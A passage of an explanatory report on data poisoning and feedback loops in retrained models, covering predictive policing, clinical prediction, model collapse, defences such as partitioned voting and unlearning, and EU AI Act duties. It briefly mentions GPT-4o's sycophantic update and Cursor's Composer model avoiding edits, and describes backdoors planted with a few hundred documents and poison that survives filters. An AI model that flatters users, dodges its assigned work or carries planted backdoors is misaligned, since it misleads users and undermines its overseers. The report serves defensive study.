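A developer who finds a gap between groups can correct it during training, but the correction may give a manipulator more influence. Suppose the lender reweights its data so that A and B each carry half of the total weight. Each of B's records then has far more influence than each of A's. The 100 false records are one-sixth of B's 600 records, so their share of the total weight rises from 1% to 8.3%.

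Experiments support this objection. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attacker who controls 10% of the training data in COMPAS and in Adult, a dataset based on census records. Models trained with a fairness requirement lost more accuracy than models trained without one.

That is a good reason to protect a small group's data especially carefully, but not to give up on fairness. The comparison is about accuracy, and a corrected model that has lost more accuracy may still treat the groups more equally than an uncorrected one. Konstantinov and Lampert's result applies to every training method, including those that ignore fairness, so a developer can't avoid the problem by dropping the correction. They also cite work showing that fairness requirements can cancel out the effects of some kinds of corrupted data. Developers can also use the attackers'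 mathematics to make a model fairer. Solans and colleagues describe "antidote" data, which developers add to a training set for this purpose.

Measuring fairness also helps a developer detect attacks. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people in both groups, and an attack raises the error rate for group B to 30%. If B is 5% of the population, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11%, which a developer could easily mistake for normal monthly variation. A report broken down by group would show the 20-point increase for B.

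The report is reliable only if it uses enough data about B. A random test sample of 1,000 people includes about 50 from B, and chance alone can move their measured error rate by about 8 points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for the 950 people in A. An attack that raised B's error rate by 5 points could therefore stay hidden for months. The lender can reduce B's margin of error to less than 3 points by testing on 500 of B's records, if it can find that many it trusts.

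The lender also has to know who B's members are. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that, for privacy reasons, companies often don't collect this information when they make decisions, so a biased model can stay in service for a long time. Even a wide gap doesn't prove that somebody caused it on purpose, as the unresolved dispute over Sweeney's arrest advertisements shows.

Monitoring by group works best against an attacker who targets a group that the company already tracks. A lender could compare error rates by gender and race every week and still not notice that its model had started rejecting applicants who rent their homes and work at night.

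## Reliability when a model's errors return as training data

A retrained model can get worse without an attacker, because its mistakes can end up in the data used to train its successor. Reliability here means performance that holds across updates, so a model that is accurate at deployment is still unreliable if each round of retraining makes it a little worse.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

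Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where police should patrol. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning*, boyd pointed out that such records reflect where police "have chosen to spend time". In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out what happens when the results of new patrols go back into the software.

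They modelled one officer and two areas, A and B, as an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area's share of the balls is therefore both its estimated share of crime and its chance of getting the next patrol.

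Suppose a patrol uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, and patrols are divided according to each area's share of past crime records. B has 52% of the crime, but in the long run it gets all the patrols. If B has 60% of the records, for example, 1,000 patrols produce about 66 new records from B and 40 from A, so B accounts for 62% of the new records. Its share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its share of patrols tends to keep rising.

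If the areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. With ten balls of each colour, a manipulator who adds ten false records for A raises A's expected share of patrols from 50% to 67%. The expected share then stays at 67% however long the officer patrols, because new records on average reproduce the existing split.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, since reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this using estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it received all of them when the urn model used only officers' discoveries. Their formula gives it about 60% when reports and discoveries count equally.

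One correction for predictive policing data discards crime records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. Suppose two areas have the same 10% crime rate, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets the other 100. Officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine from each, which reflects the areas' equal crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol, a commercial policing program. The program's estimates varied widely between runs, but with the correction they fluctuated around the true ratio. The correction only filters the program's input, so a police department could use it without access to the code. However, it discards 82 of the 100 records in the example above. It also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge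 evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, which might stop the correction from working.

### When retraining settles

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the idea in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

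They write D(θ) for the data that arise when a model with parameters θ is in service. Each round of retraining then finds

θₜ₊₁ = argmin E[L(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
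- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best parameters.
- **β** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks that distance toward zero. If it is 1 or more, retraining may or may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could have a similar problem if it sent every driver to the road it had predicted would be empty.

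Neural networks generally don't satisfy the theorem's curvature condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to them by treating the data as dependent on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be the best one. In another example from *Performative Prediction*, with numbers filled in, the stable model predicts an outcome for 77% of a group, and 77% experience it. A second model predicts 90%, which pushes the actual rate up to 80%. The second model overestimates the rate, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because the outcomes have become easier to predict. If the outcome is defaulting on a loan, the borrowers would have good reason to prefer the stable model, since fewer of them default under it.

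### What an attacker adds to the loop

A simpler model shows how an attack interacts with a feedback loop. Let θ be a bank's predicted default rate for some group of borrowers, in per cent, and suppose each round of retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = aθₜ + b

where a is the fraction of any change in the prediction that returns in the next round's data. This toy is separate from the theorem. Here a is the exact multiplier in one loop, while εβ/γ is an upper limit for a whole class of loops, some of which settle even when the limit is above 1.

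With a = 0.5 and b = 5, the prediction settles at 10%. With a = 1.1 and b = −1, a prediction of exactly 10% also reproduces itself, but any departure from it grows. An attacker now adds false records that raise the prediction to 14%, once:

| Rounds after the attack | a = 0.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 16.4% |
| Share of the push left after five rounds | 3% | 161% |

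Clean data undo the attack in the first loop, but in the second, the damage keeps growing even if the attacker stops after one round. A chance error of four points would have caused the same damage, so the bank has a reliability problem even if nobody attacks it. An attacker has the advantage of choosing the error's direction and timing.

A persistent attacker can also exploit a loop that settles. If the attacker adds four points in every round, the total shift approaches 4/(1 − a) points, which is 8 when a is 0.5 and 40 when a is 0.9. A developer can therefore learn little from a one-off recovery test about how well a model would withstand the gradual poisoning described earlier, unless they also measure a.

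### Clinical models that change their own labels

Hospitals can't avoid these problems simply by never retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. It measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random child who was admitted above a random child who was not. An unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a version retrained every week had an AUC of 0.838 in 2024.

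Retraining is riskier when doctors act on the predictions. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records. The next version learns from that record to make the same mistake about similar patients.

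A simulation of model errors returning as training data used about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive care unit. Models were trained on the earliest three years of records and retrained annually, and every false prediction of death became a recorded death. This is a worst case, because real doctors would overrule some predictions and some patients would survive anyway.

The choice of threshold, the score above which the model predicts death, had a large effect. The threshold that gave the best initial balance of errors produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold, which produced false alarms for 9% of these patients, gave better long-term results on average. The most complex neural network did better than a simple classifier without feedback but deteriorated much faster with it, because it could fit the corrupted labels more closely.

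Keeping old data helped. When the researchers trained on a sliding window of recent data, frequent small updates did more damage than occasional large ones, but frequency made no significant difference when they kept everything. Suppose a hospital starts with 10,000 clean records and adds 1,000 a month, of which 10% have corrupted labels. After ten months, 5% of its full archive is corrupt, compared with 10% of a window that holds the latest 5,000 records. The archive's advantage comes from the initial clean records, so a hospital that began collecting data only after it deployed the model would not have it.

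Adam and colleagues also tested methods for finding the corrupted records. On a credit dataset, none did better than chance. A much cruder method worked best on the intensive care data. It excluded every patient the model had flagged, because only those patients' labels could have changed. However, this means the only serious cases the model can learn from are those it missed.

A correct prediction can also corrupt a label. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the records show a warning and no emergency, which looks like a false alarm. Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied this problem in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025). They examined CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to see how often alerts prevented harm,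 then used the results to simulate retraining. The effect on AUC was below 2% at each retraining but added up over time.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) identifies a related danger in replacing an old risk score. If the old score prompted doctors to treat high-risk patients, a new score fitted to the results will underestimate those patients' risk without treatment. When the hospital switches to the new score, doctors may stop giving such patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

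### Models trained on generated text

Developers of generative models face a similar loop when they train on web pages that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline "model collapse". Successive models first lose rare content, then converge on a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data.

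Sampling alone can remove rare information when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If developers generate 1,000 sentences and train the next model only on those, the chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the disease has disappeared, later models trained the same way cannot recover it. Real models add errors because they don't fit their training data perfectly.

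Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance on real text declined when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. The runs that kept 10% also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

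The main objection is that developers don't have to discard their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse can be avoided by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a model that estimates an average. Let s be the variance of the estimate from the first, real dataset, and let each later round generate a dataset of the same size. If every dataset replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance is 100s. If the datasets accumulate, the error from round i counts for only 1/i of the estimate, so the variance is

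s(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100²) ≈ 1.63s

and it never exceeds 1.65s, however many rounds follow. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives proofs of the same contrast for linear regression. The test error grows without limit when data are replaced and stays bounded on average when they accumulate.

Later research mostly supports the view that collapse depends on training conditions. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that an image-style generative model stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh and real. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work in which stability depends on the quality of the first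 model, the share of real data and the growth of the dataset.

Studies disagree about how much generated data is safe. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a small proportion significantly harmed performance in some studies, while other studies avoided collapse completely. Developers who collect web pages may not know the proportion in their data, because model-written text is rarely labeled.

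This research calls data "real" if they come from the original source, whether or not they are accurate, so a false page written by a person counts as real data. Fresh human material protects a model from its own errors, but it also lets manipulators insert false claims. An archive that preserves rare facts also preserves any false claims planted in it.

### Tests that share the model's errors

Developers often test a retrained model on recent data from the same stream that trained it. Suppose a spam filter's developers set aside 1,000 labelled emails as a test, and manipulators have reported 100 of them, all advertisements for one product, as "not spam". The old filter classifies every email correctly, but it scores 90% because 100 of the labels are false. A new filter that has learned to let the advertisements through scores 100%. The developers would release the manipulated filter because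 it seemed better. If the test emails had correct labels from a trusted source, the old filter would score 100% and the new one 90%.

The problem in the intensive care example can arise without false labels. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care, and the model flags 100 patients, including 50 of those 80, so half its warnings are wrong. If doctors then stop treating the 50 wrongly flagged patients and they die as a result, the records will contain 130 deaths, and all 100 warnings will appear correct. Adam and colleagues warn that a deteriorating model can appear to improve in this way.

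A good overall score can also hide a growing bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled part of its own future training data over 90 rounds. When the model labelled half the new images, its accuracy rose by 2.4%, mainly because the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, but it also became more likely to label images as dogs. This bias grew faster when the model labelled 80% of the new images.

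*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its predictions remain accurate, and that lower accuracy after deployment may mean that doctors are preventing the outcomes the model predicts. An operator who automatically retrains whenever measured accuracy falls could therefore replace a model that was helping patients.

Checking the model only on patients whom doctors did not treat avoids outcomes that the model changed, but it can cause false alarms. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues point out that most of these patients had low predicted risk to begin with. If doctors come to trust the model more, the untreated group changes, and the model can appear to have deteriorated when it has not.

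Checking a random sample of predictions works better. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a model that helps doctors avoid unnecessary laboratory tests. When doctors skip a test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. If the hospital runs a random 5% of the skipped tests anyway and counts each result 20 times, it can estimate what all the skipped tests would have shown. In the paper's simulations, a method of this kind corrected the gap between measured and actual performance. Ensign and colleagues' correction uses the same statistical principle.

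A hospital can order a few extra blood tests, but it can't withhold treatment from random patients to see whether they die. When treatment can't be withheld, Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and asking their doctors for an opinion before and after they see the model's prediction. Random sampling also doesn't reveal whether a label is honest, so it is better for measuring a model's influence on its data than for detecting an attacker.

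### Attack, drift or self-inflicted error

An operator whose data have changed may have to decide whether the model changed the data, the world changed, or somebody manipulated the data. *Performative Prediction* assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which suggests a test. If the operator puts an old version back into service and the old pattern returns, the newer model probably caused the change. Comparing cases that the model influenced with a random group that it did not influence gives similar evidence.

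| Check | Self-inflicted error | Real drift | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cases outside the model's influence change too? | Little or not at all | Yes | Only if the attacker can reach them |
| Does restoring the old model restore the old data? | Usually, if people's behaviour is reversible | No | Only if the attacker was reacting to the new model |
| Do independent checks confirm the labels? | Often, because the outcomes really happened | Yes | Often not, though some attacks use correct labels |

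The last column is the least certain, because an attacker can adapt to the checks. The categories also overlap. For example, the theory of performative prediction includes loan applicants who change their applications to suit a bank's model, but some of them may also be lying. Statistical tests can show that a model's predictions affect its data, but, as with Sweeney's advertisements, they can't establish intent.

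The operator can pause retraining before knowing whether an attack or the model's own errors caused the problem. In either case, the first steps are to stop training on the suspect data, restore a version from before the change, and test it on data that neither the model nor outsiders could have altered. For example, OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update without knowing how much users' ratings had contributed to the problem.

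Pausing retraining does more harm when the drift is real, but often not much more if the pause is short. The paediatric model did not perform significantly worse with monthly retraining than with weekly retraining, so the hospital could have spent several weeks investigating with little loss of performance. A news classifier or a recommendation system might get worse faster.

The right fix before retraining resumes depends on what caused the decline. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the precise cause before they change the model, and then to repeat every test they ran before its first release. After an attack, the operator should remove the false data and limit the accounts that supplied them. If the model's own decisions led to the error, it will return unless the operator changes how those decisions determine future training data. If the world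 has changed, the model needs to be trained on the new data.

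## Controls on retraining data and what the law requires

Developers can limit the damage from false data when the data arrive, during training, and before a new model reaches all its users. Their last chance is to remove the data after an attack. Every control depends on assumptions that some manipulators can break.

### When data arrive

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and how it changed. Lorica and Loukides argue that a company without such records cannot know whether anyone has corrupted its data. They recommend datasheets, which contain answers to a standard set of questions about a dataset's sources, collection and biases. Software can then compare new data with the datasheet. If 3% of ratings normally come from accounts less than a week old and the figure jumps to 30%, the company should find out why before retraining the model.

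A record can show that an account gave a rating on 3 May, but not whether the person meant it. Records are more useful after an attack, when the company needs to find everything that came from the same source. Keeping them means storing more information about users. Lorica and Loukides also recommend auditing who can access important data and removing access from people who don't need it. This helps against insiders, who never have to pass the checks on users' accounts.

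Account checks and caps on each account's contribution work best together. Suppose an attack needs k examples, the company trains on at most c examples from each account, and it costs a to get an account past the checks. The attack then costs about

a · k/c

Hillel and colleagues needed 100 false ratings to change a model's choice between two financial stories. Without a cap on ratings per account, one account could supply them all. With a cap of five and accounts at $2 each, the manipulator needs 20 accounts, which cost $40. If a phone check raises the price of an account to $10, the attack costs $200, which would deter few businesses. The cap also has to apply to the whole training set. If the company accepts five ratings a month from each account and keeps them all, two accounts can supply 100 in ten months.

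Phone checks exclude honest people who can't or won't give a number, and a per-user cap discards much of what the most active users contribute. Neither control stops a campaign by real people. Someone who runs many websites can similarly get around a cap on each site. If a developer accepted only two pages from each of the Pravda network's roughly 150 sites, the network could still supply 300 pages, more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

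Manipulators can also exploit the penalties for manipulation. Lorica and Loukides describe people who post fake reviews for an Amazon seller. When the seller removes the reviews, Amazon bans the seller for tampering.

Holding data back before training gives users time to report abuse and gives the company time to find linked accounts. The delay works only if somebody notices the manipulation before it ends. It also doesn't suit the fastest retraining loops. Cursor's method for Tab needs suggestions from the current version, and after a 24-hour delay the data would be 12 to 16 versions out of date. A chat model that changes every ten weeks could wait two weeks with much less disruption.

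Filters detect bad data by its content, so they work only if the poison differs from honest data in a way the developer can recognise. A 2026 preprint, *Phantom Transfer*, reports poison that survived 11 defences applied to the training data. Filters can also delete much of the honest data about minorities, as the blocklist for the C4 dataset did.

An imperfect filter can still defeat an attack if it leaves too few poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100. A filter that caught 80% of 250 planted documents would leave 50, which is probably too few. But if the manipulator planted 1,250, the same filter would leave 250.

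### Limiting each contributor's influence

A developer can also limit the effect of false data that nobody has recognised. Suppose a model learns from n contributors, and each person's data would move its parameters a certain distance. The developer shortens any move longer than C and then averages them all. A manipulator with m accounts can push the average by at most

mC/n

An attacker with 100 of 10,000 accounts can shift the model by 0.01C per round. If nothing counteracts these shifts, 100 rounds in the same direction add up to C. The limit also weakens honest contributions that are large because they contain something new.

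Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that the model reveals little about whether any one person's data were included. In its strict form, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and m people by at most e^(mε). A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, ten accounts can make a harmful result at most 2.7 times as likely, but the limit for 100 accounts is about 22,000 times, which is no real protection. Lorica and Loukides discuss the method as a way to protect privacy, and warn that it makes training much slower and that few developers know how to use it.

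### Voting by separately trained models

Stronger guarantees are possible if no single model is trained on all the data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k partitions, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a partition using only the example's own content, so adding other examples can't change its partition. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one partition and one model, and changes at most one vote.

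Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 that an email is spam. Each switched vote narrows the gap by two, so after 119 examples have been added or removed, "spam" still wins by at least 501 to 499. One more change could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another. The guarantee therefore covers only 59 altered examples.

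A guarantee that covers a limited number of examples is weak if one account can submit hundreds of them. The company could instead use each account's identifier to assign all its data to one partition. Levine and Feizi's argument is about examples, but it would then apply to accounts as well. An attacker with 119 fake or hijacked accounts could not change the result, however much data each supplied, because each account's data would stay in its own partition. For web pages, the company could assign whole domains to partitions.

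The method makes each model learn from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on three image collections:

| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
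| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | Not applicable |

The last column gives the largest attack at which at least half the test images are still certain to be classified correctly. The final row has no figure because the system classified fewer than half of them correctly even without an attack. Each of its 1,000 models was trained on about 50 images and was correct 23% of the time.

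If outsiders can change only the labels, the models can all train on the full set of unlabelled pictures, which gives much better results. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels. It would suit a company whose staff choose the material that users rate, but not Gmail, where spammers write the emails, or a chatbot whose users write the prompts.

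Partitioned voting also works against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained without poison. If it does, the attack is evasion, and protecting the training data can't stop it.

Researchers have improved partitioned voting, but there may be little left to gain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, partitioned voting with such a learner is within a constant factor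 of the best possible defence, and the most promising improvement would be a learner that needs fewer clean examples.

Continuous retraining lets a manipulator add accounts over time until they exceed the number the guarantee covers. A manipulator who opens ten accounts a month will have 120 after a year, one more than the vote in the example can withstand. Training only on data from the last six months would limit the number to 60, but the company would lose the protection that older data give against a new attack.

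Voting is also difficult to use for a chatbot. The developer would have to train many large models, each on a small share of the data, and run them all for every reply. Two good replies rarely use the same words, so the votes would be hard to count.

### Learning only from comparisons

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes BBoxER, a method for the last stage of a language model's training. BBoxER makes a partly random change to a small part of the model and checks whether the changed version does better than the best one so far. In a live service, users could decide this by majority vote. Training uses only the winner of each comparison, so 100 comparisons between two versions pass at most 100 bits of information from the data into the model, about as much as 12 characters of plain text.

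Suppose there are b comparisons, s people vote in each, and a manipulator controls m of the votes. According to Labiad and colleagues, the probability that the manipulator changes the final model is at most

b(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The manipulator can reverse a comparison only when the honest vote is nearly tied. If s people choose at random, the gap between the two sides is typically around √s votes, so the chance that m votes can reverse the result falls as s grows. Multiplying this chance by b accounts for all the comparisons.

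With a million votes in each of 100 comparisons, the limit is 12% if the manipulator controls one vote per comparison and 84% if they control ten. With 13 or more, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The formula's limits also seem slightly too low, because if honest users choose at random, a manipulator who can see the votes and push either way has about a 15% chance with one vote per comparison.

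Real manipulators would often do worse, because honest users do not usually choose at random. If 51% of a million people prefer one version, it leads by 20,000 votes, and 13 false votes would not change the result. Manipulators can mostly change the result only when honest users like the versions about equally. That could still matter if the versions differ in a way that few honest users notice.

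The experiments were much too small for this guarantee. They mainly used 7,473 school mathematics problems and used the answers to decide which version was better. For 150 comparisons with one manipulated result in each, the formula gives more than 200%. The main experiments tested how well the models learned and how easily an outsider could identify their training data, but not how the models responded to poisoning.

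BBoxER can't use gradients, the calculations that show how to adjust every parameter to reduce the loss. It therefore takes only a few hundred training steps, each requiring a full pass through the data. In the experiments, it adjusted between about 4,000 and 266,000 parameters in models with billions. After 300 comparisons, a version of Llama 3.1 improved from 77.3% to 78.6% on new mathematics problems, and a version of Qwen 2.5 from 80.0% to 83.6%.

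In a separate comparison using Llama, the researchers reported an improvement of 7.88 after five passes of ordinary fine-tuning, against 1.97 for BBoxER after 300 comparisons and 2.05 for fine-tuning with differential privacy. BBoxER also can't remove poison that entered the model during earlier training.

### Before release

A trusted test set prevents false labels from making a manipulated model look better than one trained on clean data. The developers choose the examples, check the labels themselves and keep both out of the retraining loop. This takes staff time, and they have to update the set as real-world conditions change.

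Frequent releases can also wear out a test. A version that passes may have been lucky on those particular examples, and the chance of such luck increases each time developers reuse them. Labiad and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a dataset can support, and the same mathematics applies to a release test if each decision is a pass or a fail and later versions depend on the test only through those decisions. With s examples, the measured accuracy is within ε of the true figure with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of decisions is at most

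(2sε² + ln δ)/ln 2 − 1

With 10,000 test examples, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the limit is 66 decisions. A company that tested a new version every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would reach it in two weeks. With one update every ten weeks, reaching it would take more than 12 years. The limit is a worst case, and a test doesn't suddenly fail there, but frequent updates require new test material much more often.

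Breaking test results down by group can reveal harm that an average hides, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

Releasing a new version to a few users first can catch faults the tests missed, but a short trial can miss rare ones. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one request out of ten million. A one-day trial on 1% of Tab's 400 million daily requests would cover four million requests and have about a 33% chance of including a dangerous one. A two-hour trial would have about a 3% chance. Even if the fault appears during the trial, somebody has to recognise it, and the users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update seemed to like it.

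If a fault gets through, rolling back to an earlier version protects users only if that version predates the attack. After months of gradual poisoning, last week's model may be almost as bad as today's. Operators also have to remove the false data from the training set, or the next round of retraining will bring the fault back.

### Repairing a poisoned model

The most reliable repair is to restore a clean snapshot of the model and its data, then retrain on data the company trusts. To do this, the company has to know when the attack began. It also loses any useful data that arrived later, unless it can separate that from the poisoned data. For a large model, the computing costs can be very high.

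Machine unlearning takes less computing than full retraining. It aims to adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one the full set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method consistently matched full retraining.

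In one experiment, 750 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 reduced an image classifier's accuracy:

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 81.67% |
| More training on the clean pictures | 87.71% |
| Retraining only the last layers from scratch | 49.90% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.24% |

Further training on clean data worked well here but usually failed against poison that targeted particular pictures. Some methods also worked on only one kind of model. For example, reversing the training steps that used the poison helped an image classifier but not a language model.

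A standard test, which checks for signs that an example was in the training data, would have missed many of these failures because most of the methods appeared to pass it. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test by adding faint random noise to some training images. After unlearning, they could still find a statistical link between the models and that noise.

Experiments on simpler models support two proposed reasons why poison is hard to remove. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary examples, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. More training on clean data therefore leaves much of the change in place.

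Later work has found partial solutions. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the developers had identified all the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the attack. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) reports better results in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send updates instead of raw data. Its method removed the malicious devices' influence within 20 rounds, and after light fine-tuning the model's accuracy was comparable to a retrained model's.

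Partitioning also reduces the retraining needed for exact removal. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) includes SISA as a comparison, training ten models on separate parts of the data and retraining only those whose parts contained poison. If 100 bad examples are scattered at random, they will probably affect all ten parts, so all ten models will need retraining. But if the company keeps each account's data together and one account supplied all 100, it has to retrain only one model.

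These repairs are less useful when developers can't find all the poisoned data. Even full retraining is no longer a safe standard, because the data they missed goes into the new model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for removing triggers when only some of the poisoned data is known. Unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

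Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that people can manipulate a model by requesting that data be deleted, so companies should also be careful about whose deletion requests they act on.

### How boyd's remedies compare

Monitoring, one of the remedies that boyd proposed, has some practical support, since Cursor's engineers used it to discover that Composer was avoiding edits. But monitoring needs a reference for comparison that outsiders can't change. Lorica and Loukides warn that monitoring software that uses machine learning can itself be attacked, and the anomaly detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied are an example.

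A company can replace some of the guesses in its security plans by having staff or white hat trolls test its systems. In the attack simulations Lorica and Loukides describe, testers try to achieve a real attacker's goal, such as controlling a system by poisoning its inputs. They could measure how much it costs to get an account past the checks, or how many planted documents get through the filters. If the testers fail, a real attacker might still succeed. The company can also assess a dataset's biases to get a baseline for later comparisons, but this can't establish who caused a change.

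All of boyd's remedies help people find manipulation. She did not propose methods such as partitioned voting and BBoxER, which limit the influence of data that nobody has found suspicious. She also said little about repairing a model after an attack. These are the largest gaps in her list, because the evidence on filtering and unlearning supports her warning that developers won't find all the bad data.

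### Binding duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for dealing with feedback loops and data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The article would normally cover a model that scores loan applicants, but not a spam filter or a code editor's autocomplete.

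The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text from before the Act's amendment in July 2026. Paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. This duty applies even if nobody is attacking the system. It clearly covers a model that learns while in service. It is less clear whether it covers a model that a company retrains in-house and re-releases once a year, although the feedback loop can be just as harmful.

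Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. The word "unauthorised" may exclude feedback manipulation, because a user who gives dishonest ratings may be authorised to use the rating button. But the paragraph explicitly mentions attempts to manipulate training data, so a provider would be unwise to assume that feedback manipulation is excluded.

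Article 15 requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, without prescribing a particular defence. A provider therefore doesn't have to use partitioned voting, but would need to explain why its own measures are adequate. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

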